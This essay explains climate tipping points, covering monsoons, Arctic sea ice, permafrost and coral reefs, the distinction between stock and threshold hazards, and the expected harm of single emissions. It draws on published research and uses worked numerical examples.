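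Carbon dioxide and sulphate also have opposite effects on monsoon rainfall. On the Monsoon Planet, a belt of high pressure holds back the moist wind before the rainy season. More carbon dioxide weakens this belt and increases rainfall, while more sulphate does the reverse. The newest climate models project about 5.3% more Indian monsoon rain for each degree of global warming. Greenhouse gases can still cause serious harm by making very wet seasons more frequent, but their direct effect moves the monsoon away from any threshold on the dry side. An indirect risk remains because a collapse of the AMOC could shift the tropical rains.

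Sulphate aerosols reduce monsoon rainfall. Massimo Bollasina and colleagues attributed much of the decline in South Asian rainfall in the second half of the 20th century to aerosols. In 2015, Will Steffen and colleagues proposed a regional limit of 0.25 for aerosol optical depth, the level at which particles scatter or absorb about 22% of the direct light from an overhead sun. This limit is precautionary, and no one has observed aerosols tipping a monsoon. In Boos and Storelvmo's simulations, a 16-fold increase in sulphate emissions cut rainfall by 1 to 2 millimetres a day over large parts of South Asia and the northern Indian Ocean, with no abrupt shift.

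If sulphate could push a monsoon past a threshold, the total emitted over past decades would hardly matter. A region's emissions could exceed the safe limit in one heavily polluted summer and fall back below it the next. That limit would be a maximum rate of emissions that applied every year, rather than a lifetime budget like the carbon budget for 1.5°C.

Deforestation behaves more like a stock, because cleared land adds up until forest regrows. In a 2017 model built on the moisture-advection feedback, Niklas Boers and colleagues found a tipping point in South America after the loss of 30% to 50% of the Amazon rainforest. Modeled rainfall in the remaining western forest fell by up to 40%. The same feedback could produce a threshold in either a stock hazard or a flow hazard, depending on which human activity triggers it.

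### The four questions for monsoons

Extra sulphate reduces monsoon rain whether or not a tipping point exists, but only while its particles are in the air. Thejna Tharammal, another co-author of the review, told Earth Commission that India treats a 10% drop in average rainfall as a drought. Harm to farmers can therefore rise steeply even if the monsoon itself responds smoothly.

The emissions that pushed a monsoon past a threshold would be easier to identify than those that did so for an ice sheet, because only recent emissions from a limited number of countries would matter. Governments could reduce them before the next rainy season. But rainfall also varies naturally. In 2002, India had extremely little rain in July and September and average rain in the rest of the season, which Levermann and colleagues suggest could be an example of switching between two states. It would be hard to show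 that pollution had caused a single season like this.

Nobody yet knows at what level pollution would become dangerous, or whether such a level exists. Levermann told PIK that monsoons may offer an unusual chance to find their tipping point from observations, because they cross it every year and return. Those crossings can show when rain starts and stops under present conditions, but researchers still need models to find out how much pollution would prevent the rain from starting at all.

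A monsoon that failed because of sulphate could probably recover within a year or so if emissions fell, since the particles would be gone in weeks and the air dries out every winter anyway. Recovery could take much longer in West Africa if the vegetation had died, or in South America if people had cleared the forest.

Global Tipping Points says that more than 3 billion people in South and Southeast Asia depend on vulnerable monsoons, and Katzenberger and Levermann estimate that monsoon rainfall is crucial to farming that feeds more than 2 billion people. The Earth Commission estimates that tropical monsoons affect nearly two-thirds of the world's population, or roughly 5.5 billion people. For those who depend on a single harvest, one failed season could do lasting damage even if the rain returned the next year.

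## Arctic sea ice, permafrost and coral reefs: no global threshold, or many local ones

Arctic summer sea ice probably has no tipping point. It shrinks as the Arctic warms and would grow back if the Arctic cooled. Permafrost and coral reefs can change abruptly in one valley or along one stretch of coast, but thresholds differ from place to place, so the worldwide loss can rise smoothly. Since October 2025, coral scientists have argued over whether reefs also share a worldwide threshold that warming has already passed.

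### Why the summer ice grows back

Melting sea ice exposes darker water, which speeds up further melting. Simple models built around this feedback can produce a tipping point, but the result depends heavily on how they represent other processes. In *Recovery mechanisms of Arctic summer sea ice*, Tietsche, Notz and colleagues (2011) tested for a tipping point in a full climate model. They turned all the northern hemisphere's sea ice into water on 1 July, the date that gives the feedback its greatest effect, and then let the model run freely. They did this at five points between 1980 and 2060 as the simulated climate warmed, with three runs each time.

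The Arctic Ocean stayed largely open until November, then froze quickly. September ice returned to its usual extent by the fifth year in the runs around 1980, by the fourth year in those around 2000, and by the second year in those around 2020 and 2040.

The heat budget of the 2020 runs explains the recovery. One unit here is the heat from one watt per square metre over the Arctic Ocean for a month. Removing the ice was equivalent to adding 130 units, the heat that would otherwise have gone into melting it. The darker water then absorbed about 30 more during the summer. But ice insulates the sea, and without a thick cover the water lost heat rapidly in autumn. This extra loss peaked in November at almost 40 watts per square metre, compared with about 25 watts of extra sunlight in summer. The lost heat warmed the air, which by March had radiated 40 more units to space and drawn in 70 fewer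 from lower latitudes. About two-thirds of the 160 extra units had gone within nine months. Thin ice also grows faster than thick ice, which sped up the recovery.

In the fold equation, a push this large would have moved the system into a second stable state if one had existed. The ice came back, which is strong evidence against such a state in this model. However, the model was coarse, and the extra heat stayed in the top 50 metres of water, so the runs could not show what a lasting change in the deeper ocean would do. The result agrees with earlier work by David Schröder and William Connolley, who found in 2007 that sea ice in a pre-industrial climate recovered from complete removal within a few years. In 2025, Global Tipping Points also judged Arctic summer sea ice unlikely to reach a tipping point, although it considered one possible for Antarctic sea ice.

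Continued warming can melt the Arctic's summer sea ice even without a tipping point. In Tietsche and colleagues' simulation without any artificial ice removal, the Arctic Ocean was typically ice-free by the end of summer from 2070 onward.

### Permafrost thaws abruptly in one place at a time

Permafrost is ground that stays frozen all year. It holds the remains of plants, and when it thaws, microbes break these down and release carbon dioxide and methane. Some permafrost also contains large amounts of ice. Global Tipping Points' *Permafrost* (2023) describes how the surface sinks and lakes, slumps or gullies form when this ice melts and drains away. Water conducts heat into the ground and lake edges crumble, so the thaw spreads. Land prone to such changes covers about 20% of the Arctic permafrost region, and the abrupt thaw could add roughly 40% to permafrost carbon emissions.

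These local changes can be irreversible because the lost ground ice does not return. Nitzbon, Schneider von Deimling and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence in *No respite from permafrost-thaw impacts in the absence of a global tipping point* and concluded that the changes do not add up to a tipping point for permafrost as a whole. Several feedbacks speed up thaw locally or regionally, but the total response to warming remains "quasilinear", or close to a straight line. Carbon release should therefore rise roughly in step with warming.

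Carbon released by thawing permafrost warms the whole planet, which thaws more permafrost. This would become a runaway process only if each round of thaw caused at least as much further thaw. Jan Nitzbon says in a press text carried by ScienceBlog that the projected emissions would not cause a global surge in warming by the end of this century. He calls it misleading to present permafrost as a global tipping element.

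The 2025 assessment by Global Tipping Points nevertheless lists land permafrost among the systems that probably have a tipping point around 1.5°C. Part of this disagreement is about scale, since the assessment describes permafrost tipping as regional and has only medium confidence in it. If Nitzbon and colleagues are right, 1.5°C may matter a great deal in one region without being a limit for the whole Arctic. They also warn that the lack of a global limit is not reassuring, because every increment of warming exposes more land to thaw, with no threshold below which warming might seem acceptable.

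### Have coral reefs passed their limit?

Corals get much of their energy from algae that live in their tissue. When the water becomes too warm, they lose the algae and turn white, which scientists call bleaching. Bleached corals can recover, but they are more likely to die or become diseased.

Scientists measure the heat that causes bleaching in degree heating weeks, which are the number of degrees above a local limit multiplied by the number of weeks. The limit is usually the historical average for the warmest month. If that average is 28°C, four weeks at 29°C amount to four degree heating weeks. The standard satellite maps use four as the level at which bleaching begins and eight as the level at which corals begin to die.

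In October 2025, the University of Exeter announced in a press release that warm-water reefs "are passing" their tipping point, the first in the Earth system to be reached. The second Global Tipping Points report, on which the release was based, puts that point at 1.2°C of global warming, with a range of 1.0°C to 1.5°C. It also puts the probability that reefs will tip if warming stabilises at 1.5°C at more than 99%. This probability is hardly separate evidence, since 1.5°C is also the top of the estimated range.

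Some news reports went further than the scientists. Science News' *Coral collapse signals Earth’s first climate tipping point* (2025) declared that the planet had "officially passed" the tipping point. In *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* (2025), McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta, who worked on the report's coral chapter, write that not everything is lost and that the decline is a process. They expect no functioning reefs to survive at any meaningful scale unless warming stabilises below 1.2°C after as small an overshoot as possible.

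Warming had already passed 1.2°C by 2023, when the first report came out. McField and colleagues say they made the claim two years later because warming exceeded 1.5°C in 2024, a lasting rise to that level now seemed likely within a decade, and reefs were going through their worst bleaching event on record. The claim therefore rests largely on comparing global temperature with an estimated threshold, with the bleaching as supporting evidence.

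### What the bleaching showed

NOAA Coral Reef Watch's *Current Global Bleaching* (2026) reports that between January 2023 and September 2025, about 84.4% of the world's reef area experienced enough heat to cause bleaching. The share was 68.2% during the 2014–2017 bleaching event, 37% in 2010 and 21% in 1998.

These percentages are the share of reefs exposed to bleaching-level heat, not the share of coral that bleached or died. John Bruno, a coral ecologist, says in Science Feedback's *84% of the world’s reefs recently experienced bleaching-level heat stress* that perhaps a third to a half of corals bleach even in the worst episodes. The amount of heat needed to bleach a reef can also change. According to Terry Hughes, another coral scientist, it took twice as much heat to bleach the Great Barrier Reef in 2017 as in 2016, because the most sensitive corals had already died.

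Surveys of living coral give a better measure of the damage. The Global Coral Reef Monitoring Network's *Status of Coral Reefs of the World* (2026) combines 87,299 surveys. Hard corals covered an average of 30.2% of reefs in 1980–2009 and 27.3% in 2020–2024, a relative decline of 9.5%. Between 2023 and 2024, cover fell by 8.9% to 25.8%, the largest single-year loss on record. The data end in 2024, so they miss part of the damage.

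Each of the four global bleaching events coincided with a 6.5% to 9.9% loss of coral cover. This stepwise decline does not prove that reefs share a tipping point. Marine heatwaves come in bursts, so coral would die in bursts even if losses were proportional to heat.

The network concludes that reefs "have not crossed a point of no return". Coral cover rose by 6% between 2017 and 2019, after the third event. However, the network's simulations suggest that cover will keep falling if major disturbances come more than once a decade, and in many regions they now come every four to six years. Reefs may therefore have passed a limit on how often they can withstand damage, but the result is a continuing decline rather than a sudden collapse.

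The survey also found little sign of global self-reinforcing change. Seaweed can take over a damaged reef and hinder the return of coral, as has happened in parts of the Caribbean. Worldwide, seaweed cover has risen by 44% since the reference period, but only to 6.8%, and the network does not regard this as a global shift to seaweed.

### The dispute over the label and the limit

These two assessments conflict less than their headlines suggest. As with Greenland's ice, the temperature can pass a limit before the system has changed beyond recovery. McField and Peter Mumby, a critic of the tipping claim, both co-authored the monitoring network's report, edited by González-Rivero, Dallison and colleagues (2026).

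Researchers still disagree about how much warming reefs can survive. Mumby says in e-mc2.gr's *Planet's first catastrophic climate tipping point reached, report says* that some reefs may remain viable even at 2°C. Vogt-Vincent, McManus and Toonen (2026), in *Global coral reef collapse is not inevitable*, argue that the status of coral tipping points is uncertain and that overconfident forecasts make conservation less likely. In a comment for Oxford University with the same title, Vogt-Vincent (2026) notes that climate models project at least eight degree heating weeks on reefs almost every year by the end of the century, even if warming stays at 2°C. Vogt-Vincent objects that this calculation measures future heat against a historical limit, as though corals could not adapt.

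If corals adapted so that this limit rose from 28°C to 28.5°C, the same four weeks at 29°C would count as two degree heating weeks instead of four. Vogt-Vincent points out that corals now survive heat that killed many of them half a century ago. His group's models, which include evolution, suggest that reefs could begin to recover after 2050 if warming stays within 2°C. He is less hopeful about the Atlantic, where he expects heat-tolerant species to replace others and reefs to build up far more slowly.

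The main question is whether corals can adapt as fast as the water warms. If they cannot, the 1.2°C estimate may prove roughly right. The evidence for adaptation casts doubt on a fixed global limit, but the hopeful forecasts also depend on models, and nobody has yet observed reefs recovering under sustained warming of 1.5°C or 2°C.

### How sharp limits add up to a smooth loss

Suppose there are 1,000 reefs, and each is healthy below its own temperature limit and lost above it. If the limits are evenly spaced from 1.0°C to 2.0°C of global warming, each additional 0.1°C in that range destroys about 100 reefs. A year of emissions at the 2026 rate, which adds about 0.02°C, destroys about 20. The total loss rises in a straight line with warming, even though each reef has a sharp threshold.

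The smoothness comes from the spread of the limits. This table compares the even spread with limits clustered around 1.5°C (a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1°C) and with one limit that all the reefs share:

| Global warming | Reefs lost, evenly spaced limits | Reefs lost, clustered limits | Reefs lost, one shared limit of 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2°C | 200 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.3°C | 300 | 23 | 0 |
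| 1.4°C | 400 | 159 | 0 |
| 1.5°C | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1.6°C | 600 | 841 | 1,000 |
| 1.7°C | 700 | 977 | 1,000 |

If many reefs have similar heat limits, total coral cover can behave much as if there were a single threshold. Real reefs seem to differ widely. The monitoring network found regional changes in coral cover ranging from a loss of 48.7% to a gain of 43%. Pollution, fishing and storms explain part of that range, so it does not directly measure how much reefs' heat limits differ.

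A range of limits is easy to confuse with uncertainty about one limit. If 1,000 reefs have limits evenly spaced between 1.0°C and 2.0°C, warming of 1.4°C destroys 400 of them. If they all share one limit that could lie anywhere in that range with equal probability, there is a 40% chance of losing every reef and a 60% chance of losing none. The expected loss is 400 reefs in both cases, but only the shared limit creates a risk of losing them all at once.

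The straight line also assumes that one loss does not cause another. Let k be the average number of further losses that each loss directly causes, for example by lowering the limits of the surviving reefs. For evenly spaced limits, and as long as some reefs survive, the total at warming T becomes:

reefs lost = 1,000 × (T − 1.0) ÷ (1 − k)

With k = 0.5, each 0.1°C destroys 200 reefs instead of 100, but losses still rise in a straight line with warming. If k reaches 1, the first loss can set off a chain that destroys them all. Many local thresholds therefore add up to a global one only if they lie close together or losses spread strongly from place to place. The same reasoning applies to permafrost, where carbon from one thawed area slightly warms all the others. If Nitzbon and colleagues are right, this link is too weak to start such a chain.

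### The four questions for sea ice, permafrost and reefs

Arctic sea ice, permafrost and coral reefs all behave much like stock hazards at the global scale, because more warming generally means more loss. But locally, a small rise in temperature may do little to one reef and kill most of the coral on another.

No single emission determines the global outcome, and even the cause of a local loss can be unclear. In the Virgin Islands, many corals survived the heat of 2005 but died of disease over the next one to two years.

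When limits are local, the first places to fail provide evidence about the rest, though it comes too late to save the places that failed. Scientists can compare reefs that died with reefs that survived similar heat, but they have only one Greenland ice sheet to observe.

The three systems differ most in how reversible the damage is. Summer sea ice could return within a few years if the climate were cold enough, while melted ground ice is lost for good. Some reefs in the Indian and Pacific Oceans have recovered from severe bleaching in 7 to 15 years, but in many regions the time to recover between bleachings has already shrunk to five or six years.

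## What the climate cases show about the divide between stock and threshold hazards

In most of the systems described so far, more warming or pollution does some harm even below any threshold, so few of them are pure threshold hazards. Several are not pure stock hazards either, because a collapse would do far more harm than the small amount of warming that set it off. The distinction is still useful if people apply it to one consequence at a time.

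The table compares the cases on the four questions. The temperature ranges are published estimates that Ritchie, Steinert and colleagues (2026) collected in *The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements*.

| System | Does each unit add harm? | Is there an identifiable deciding act? | Can anyone see the limit in advance? | Can anyone undo the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
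| Greenland ice sheet | Yes, below and above the limit | No, the outcome depends on centuries of temperature | No, somewhere in 0.8–3.0°C | For a few centuries; later regrowth is disputed |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | Over centuries yes, but perhaps little before 2100 | Only a late one, when Thwaites leaves its last ridge | No, somewhere in 1.0–3.0°C | Only if the water under the shelves cools in time |
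| AMOC | Probably, and the speed of emissions may matter | No, and chance may decide | No, 1.4–8.0°C, if a temperature limit exists | A weakening probably; a shutdown perhaps not at today's carbon dioxide level |
| Monsoons | Sulphate does, for as long as it stays in the air | Perhaps one season's pollution, but hard to prove | Existence disputed; 2.0–3.5°C for West Africa | Probably within a year or so, unless vegetation is lost |
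| Arctic summer sea ice | Yes | No | Probably no limit to find | Yes, within years of cooling |
| Permafrost | Yes | No | Many local limits; a shared one at 1.0–2.3°C is disputed | Not where ground ice has melted |
| Coral reefs | Yes worldwide, unevenly on each reef | No | Partly, from the first reefs to fail; a shared limit at 1.0–1.5°C is disputed | Some reefs, if heatwaves leave them enough time |

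No government could have recognised a decisive emission at the time and refused to allow it in any of these cases. The systems differ much more in how quickly they change. Ritchie and colleagues' central estimates are that tipping takes 10 years for coral reefs, 50 for the AMOC, 2,000 for West Antarctica and 10,000 for Greenland.

### Whether the distinction survives

The argument against separating stock hazards from threshold hazards is that the same tonne of carbon dioxide contributes to both. It thaws a little more permafrost and brings the West Antarctic ice sheet slightly closer to collapse. Calling carbon dioxide a stock hazard leaves out some of the worst harm it might do, while calling it a threshold hazard suggests that emissions below the threshold are harmless. The right label also depends on scale, since one reef can die in a single hot summer while the world's coral declines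 more gradually.

The case for the distinction is that it describes how a particular harm depends on the total. Every lorry that crosses an old bridge wears the road surface a little and adds to the metal fatigue that may one day bring the bridge down. An engineer can treat the worn surface as a stock hazard and the collapse as a threshold hazard without deciding which kind of hazard a lorry is. The harm from carbon dioxide can be split in the same way:

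harm at warming T = D(T), if T is below T*

harm at warming T = D(T) + L, if T is above T*

D(T) is the harm that grows gradually with warming, L is the extra loss from a collapse, and T* is the limit. The equation applies when warming stays above the limit long enough for the collapse to happen.

This second view is more convincing, because someone who knew T* would plan differently for D and L, even though both come from the same emissions. Each tonne of emissions avoided reduces D wherever the total ends up, but avoiding L requires keeping the total below the limit. Cuts that fall short only delay or slow the loss.

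But dividing hazards into stocks and thresholds leaves out sulphate pollution, which is a flow hazard, and any AMOC collapse that depends on how fast the climate warms.

### How an unknown limit produces smooth expected harm

Suppose West Antarctica has a single sharp limit that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.0°C and 3.0°C. The range is 2°C wide, so each 0.1°C of warming within it adds 5 percentage points to the chance of having passed the limit. A year of emissions at the 2026 rate warms the planet by about 0.0195°C, so it adds just under one point:

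0.0195 ÷ 2.0 ≈ 0.0097, or 0.97 percentage points

The IPCC's range for warming per tonne gives 0.6 to 1.4 points.

Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A full collapse would raise sea level by about 3 metres, so each 0.1°C adds 15 centimetres of expected rise, and a year of emissions adds about 3 centimetres. Expected harm therefore rises in a straight line, as it would for a stock hazard, but actual harm does not. If warming stays at 2°C permanently, the expected rise from this source is 1.5 metres, but people will eventually face either about 3 metres or much less.

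The straight line comes from assuming that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in its range. Ritchie and colleagues give 1.5°C as the best estimate for West Antarctica, so the third column of this table is calculated with 1.5°C as the most likely value and the probability falling steadily to zero at 1.0°C and 3.0°C.

| Global warming | Chance of having passed a limit equally likely anywhere in the range | Chance if the limit is most likely near 1.5°C | Chance if the limit is known to be 1.5°C |
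|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2°C | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| 1.37°C (2025) | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| 1.6°C | 30% | 35% | 100% |
| 2.0°C | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| 2.5°C | 75% | 92% | 100% |
| 3.0°C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the best estimate included, a year of emissions adds almost 2 points near 1.5°C but only about 0.6 near 2.5°C. Expected harm now follows a curve, but it still has no jump, which appears only when people know where the limit is.

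These are chances of passing the limit, not of collapse, which also depends on how long the overshoot lasts, as Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025) stress in *Climate tipping is not instantaneous*. The 2026 review by Ritchie, Steinert and colleagues estimates that the world could realistically return to 1.5°C by 2100 from a peak of about 1.8°C at most. Current policies lead to 2.6°C, which is too high for a realistic return by then. Under the equal-chance assumption, the probability of having passed West Antarctica's limit is 40% at 1.8°C and 80% at 2.6°C.

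### Why people cannot find the limit by approaching it

In *Watch Your Step* (2014), Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger modelled a policymaker who does not know where a climate threshold lies. If temperature rises and nothing tips, the policymaker learns that the threshold is higher than the temperature reached.

In the example, if West Antarctica responded to warming at once, its survival at 1.37°C would show that the limit lay between 1.37°C and 3.0°C. Stopping at 1.37°C would then carry no risk, while the next 0.1°C would carry a risk of 6.1% rather than 5%, because the same probability would be spread over a narrower range.

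In a slow system, the absence of a clear change does not show that the limit is still ahead. In van den Akker and colleagues' simulations, Thwaites lost ice at about today's rate for about four centuries before its collapse accelerated. At the present pace of 0.027°C a year, the world would warm from 1.0°C to 3.0°C in about 74 years, so it could pass every possible value of the limit long before the ice loss clearly sped up. In the equal-chance example, there is still a 19% chance that the world has already passed the limit, even if the temperature is held at 1.37°C.

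Shorter delays cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If a system shows the effects of tipping ten years after it passes its limit, warming at the present pace will have exceeded that limit by 0.27°C. With a 50-year delay, it will have exceeded the limit by 1.35°C, almost as much as all the warming so far.

Anne-Sophie Crépin and Eric Nævdal's *Inertia Risk* (2020) builds such delays into an economic model by making the danger depend on a process that lags behind the physical variable people are changing. Risk can therefore keep growing after temperature stops rising, whereas in models without a delay, a temperature that has proved safe remains safe. The delay makes early caution more valuable, because waiting for evidence leaves less time to turn back.

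Signs of slower recovery do not reliably make up for the delay, because they can also appear in a system that has no tipping point. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* discusses this problem.

### Does a single emission matter?

The philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* against dismissing individual acts because their effects seem negligible. People sometimes dismiss single emissions this way, since one tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by less than a trillionth of a degree. In one of Kagan's examples, a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing on the farm, but one in every 25 triggers an order for 25 birds. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, so the expected harm is the suffering of one chicken, the same as if every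 purchase led to an order for one.

An unknown climate limit works in much the same way. At the IPCC's central value, warming the planet from 1.0°C to 3.0°C takes about 4,440 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range, each tonne has about a 1 in 4.4 trillion chance of crossing it. If a collapse would cost $100 trillion, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the expected cost is about $22 per tonne, even though almost every tonne triggers nothing.

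The same calculation applies to larger sources. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, recall that the climate scientist James Hansen told a state regulator that "even the emissions from one Iowa coal plant" could push ice sheets past a tipping point. A plant that emits 5 million tonnes a year for 50 years warms the planet by about 0.0001°C. In the West Antarctic example, the chance that this warming crosses the tipping point is about 1 in 18,000. Hansen's claim is therefore possible but very unlikely to be true of any particular plant. The expected sea-level rise is about 0.17 millimetres along coasts worldwide.

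Julia Nefsky's *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) replies to Kagan by denying that every collective harm has a trigger. Suppose a thousand tiny increases in an electric current take someone from comfort to agony. Kagan argues that at least one increase must change how the person feels. Nefsky answers that this doesn't follow, because the boundary between feeling fine and being in pain may be vague. If no single increase makes a difference, there is no trigger whose probability anyone could estimate.

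Her objection is weaker for physical damage than for pain. Sea level has a definite value even when it is unclear whether a current has "collapsed", as in the dispute over the AMOC's remnant flow. The calculation also doesn't need a sharp trigger. When natural variability helps determine whether a current collapses, an extra tonne can still make collapse slightly more likely, and even a tiny increase in the chance of an enormous loss adds to expected harm.

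Mark Budolfson raises a different difficulty in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response* (2019), which is that supply chains often contain slack. If a shop routinely throws away unsold meat, one fewer purchase may be far less likely to change the next order than Kagan's average suggests.

The climate can also have a margin before a threshold. Ritchie and colleagues put the Amazon rainforest's limit between 2.0°C and 6.0°C. If that range were right and warming peaked at 1.8°C, no tonne of emissions would have pushed the forest past its limit. Whether a tonne helps push the forest past its limit therefore depends on where warming will peak, rather than on the temperature when someone emits it. West Antarctica has no such margin, because its range begins at 1.0°C, which the world has already passed.

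A tonne of emissions can cause expected harm even though nobody will ever trace a collapse to a particular tonne. Whether this harm is a strong enough reason not to emit also depends on what the emission achieves and what people would have to give up to avoid it. Each tonne directly increases the gradual harm, D, so we can establish that harm without an argument about triggers.

### What tipping points add to the cost of a tonne

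The social cost of carbon is the money value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, by Simon Dietz and colleagues (2021), estimates how much tipping points increase it by combining published models of eight tipping points in a single model of the climate and the economies of 180 countries. In the main version of the model, the tipping points together raised the social cost of carbon by about 25%, with roughly a 10% chance of more than doubling it. Thawing permafrost and the release of frozen methane from the seabed had the largest effects.

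The 25% includes more than the effect of sharp thresholds, because the eight tipping points include permafrost and Arctic sea ice, which probably respond to warming without a global threshold. Gradual carbon release from permafrost adds to the smooth part of the damage, so an economic model should include it whether or not permafrost counts as a tipping point.

Steve Keen, Tim Lenton and colleagues criticised the estimates in a 2022 letter, particularly the finding that tipping points would reduce consumption per person by only about 1% at 3°C of warming and 1.4% at 6°C. They considered such small losses incompatible with what scientists expect from changes on this scale. Dietz and colleagues replied that the modelling was still informative, even if its results were probably a lower bound.

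That reply answers the charge that the exercise is useless, but it also means governments should not treat 25% as a best estimate. Suppose one tonne does $100 of damage without tipping points and $125 with them. If the losses from tipping were ten times as large as assumed, the total would be $350. Economists have little evidence about such losses because no modern economy has experienced the collapse of an ice sheet or the AMOC.

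The average loss also leaves out the risk. A 5% chance of losing 20% of income has the same expected cost as a certain loss of 1%, but the gamble is worse if an extra dollar matters less to people the richer they are. Under the common assumption that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, the gamble reduces expected wellbeing by about 11% more than the certain loss does. A tax based only on average losses would therefore be somewhat too low.

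Even uncertain estimates of tipping risk can change the recommended policy. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, the possibility of tipping lowers optimal peak warming by up to 0.5°C. In a 2019 *Nature* comment, reposted as Transcend's *Climate Tipping Points*, Tim Lenton and colleagues noted that some economists had found 3°C of warming optimal by assuming that tipping was very unlikely. They argued that if tipping is more likely, the same kind of analysis supports a limit of 1.5°C.

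### How one collapse changes the odds of another

The equation so far describes each collapse separately, but one collapse can make another more or less likely. Bdolach and colleagues studied these links in a model of six systems, including Greenland, West Antarctica, the AMOC and the Amazon. Each system follows the fold equation, with extra terms for the influence of the others.

Greenland's meltwater can weaken the AMOC, and at the model's strongest setting, Greenland's collapse makes an AMOC collapse ten times as likely. An AMOC collapse makes Greenland's collapse less likely to a similar degree, because less heat then reaches Greenland. Sea-level rise from Greenland can also lift West Antarctica's ice off its bed. Many of the estimates of how strongly these elements affect each other are rough judgements, and Bdolach and colleagues describe one of them as somewhat arbitrary.

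They also let each collapse change the global average temperature. Losing Greenland's ice raises it by 0.13°C, while an AMOC shutdown lowers it by 0.5°C. In the West Antarctic example, an extra 0.13°C adds 6.5 percentage points to the chance of passing the limit, although the full warming from Greenland's ice loss would take thousands of years. The cooling from an AMOC shutdown is a less reliable benefit, because the Southern Hemisphere warms even as the global average falls.

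Including these temperature changes did not change the model's overall risk of tipping, but it made large cascades less likely. This is a reason to doubt that one collapse would inevitably set off all the others. It is weaker evidence about the actual odds of a cascade, which depend on links between tipping elements that researchers can barely measure.

Meltwater from West Antarctica could either destabilize or stabilize the AMOC. Sinet, von der Heydt and Dijkstra (2025), in *West Antarctic Meltwater can Prevent an AMOC Collapse*, tested its effect in a simplified climate model. When Greenland's ice melted over 3,500 years and no meltwater came from Antarctica, the AMOC collapsed after about 1,100 years. They then repeated the run with West Antarctica melting as well, at different speeds and times.

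The effect of West Antarctica's meltwater on the AMOC depended on timing. In one run, West Antarctica began to melt 200 years after Greenland and was gone 700 years later. Its meltwater weakened the AMOC early, and the far northern part of the circulation stopped. But water continued to sink south of 55°N, and much of Greenland's later meltwater stayed further north, where it could do less damage. The AMOC remained weak but did not collapse. West Antarctica's meltwater had this protective effect only if the ice sheet collapsed within about 1,100 years and its melting peaked roughly 1,000 years before Greenland's. With other timings, the extra meltwater could hasten the AMOC's collapse.

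When Sinet and colleagues simulated Greenland melting over 1,000 years, a West Antarctic collapse could at most delay the AMOC's collapse slightly. Their model left out the AMOC's effects on the ice sheets. Its AMOC also collapsed at 0.035 Sv of Greenland meltwater, whereas the limit in a more complex model was between 0.06 and 0.16 Sv. The result is therefore better evidence that a West Antarctic collapse could possibly protect the AMOC than that it is likely to. Sinet and colleagues call such a collapse "far too dangerous to bet on".

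These links complicate the idea that each tonne simply adds harm. A tonne that makes West Antarctica more likely to collapse could, with the right timing, make the AMOC slightly safer. The total expected harm would almost certainly still rise, but nobody can calculate it by adding up the separate risks to each system.

### The dispute over the phrase "tipping point"

Kopp and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using "tipping point" as a single label for such different changes. In Malcolm Gladwell's 2000 book *The Tipping Point*, which popularized the phrase, tipping is both abrupt and self-sustaining. Ice-sheet loss is self-sustaining but slow by human standards, and Arctic summer sea ice declines in step with warming.

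They also object to the word "point". In Anastasia Romanou and colleagues' simulations, natural variability alone determined whether the AMOC collapsed under identical emissions. If the AMOC had a critical temperature, the outcome should have been the same every time. More research can reduce uncertainty about a fixed limit, but it cannot remove the effect of chance.

Kopp and colleagues also argue that uncertain limits make poor policy targets. If scientists knew that disaster began at exactly 1.50°C, governments would have good reason to go to great lengths to stop warming at 1.49°C. In the West Antarctic example, warming from 1.49°C to 1.50°C raises the chance of passing the limit by only half a percentage point. Kopp and colleagues warn that treating the Paris targets as physical limits could encourage risky emergency measures, such as putting reflective particles in the stratosphere,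 or convince people that it is too late to act. They would rather treat the targets as benchmarks and describe possible collapses as high-impact outcomes of unknown likelihood.

Their criticism of the phrase's effect on the public has less support. They cite an experiment that gave people information about gradual climate change, about tipping points or about neither. The first two groups did not differ significantly in how much control they thought people had over climate change. This counts against the hope that talk of tipping points spurs people to act, but it isn't evidence that such talk makes them give up. Kopp told Grist, an environmental news site, that the emphasis on tipping points might have made sense 20 years ago, when the effects of climate change were less obvious.

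Other researchers have responded by tightening the definition. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, reserve the term for changes with self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence. They accept that the threshold is rarely a single number. The Amazon's threshold, for example, depends on temperature, rainfall, the severity of the dry season and the extent of deforestation. In the equation, T* would therefore be lower if more of the forest had been cleared.

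*To tip or not to tip*, a preprint by Börner and Dijkstra (2026), goes further and defines a tipping event instead of a tipping point. A system tips if its response stops being proportional to the forcing, a self-amplifying feedback causes the change, and the new behaviour lasts at least as long as the transition did. The change may be slow or reversible, and the system need not have crossed any fixed level of forcing. This definition answers the objection about chance, and researchers can test it against data. However, it loses much of what made the original idea attractive to policymakers, because it no longer gives them a limit to stay below.

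Supporters of the concept still see practical value in it. The 2023 Global Tipping Points report warned that the best models probably underestimate the risks, as Scientific American's *Why ‘Tipping Points’ Are the Wrong Way to Talk about Climate Change* notes. The 2025 edition, from the University of Exeter, says that tipping processes need different governance from other climate change. Kopp and colleagues reply that this is useful only if someone can say what governments would do differently knowing a tipping point was near. They point out that some coastal planners already prepare for rapid ice-sheet loss without special rules for tipping points.

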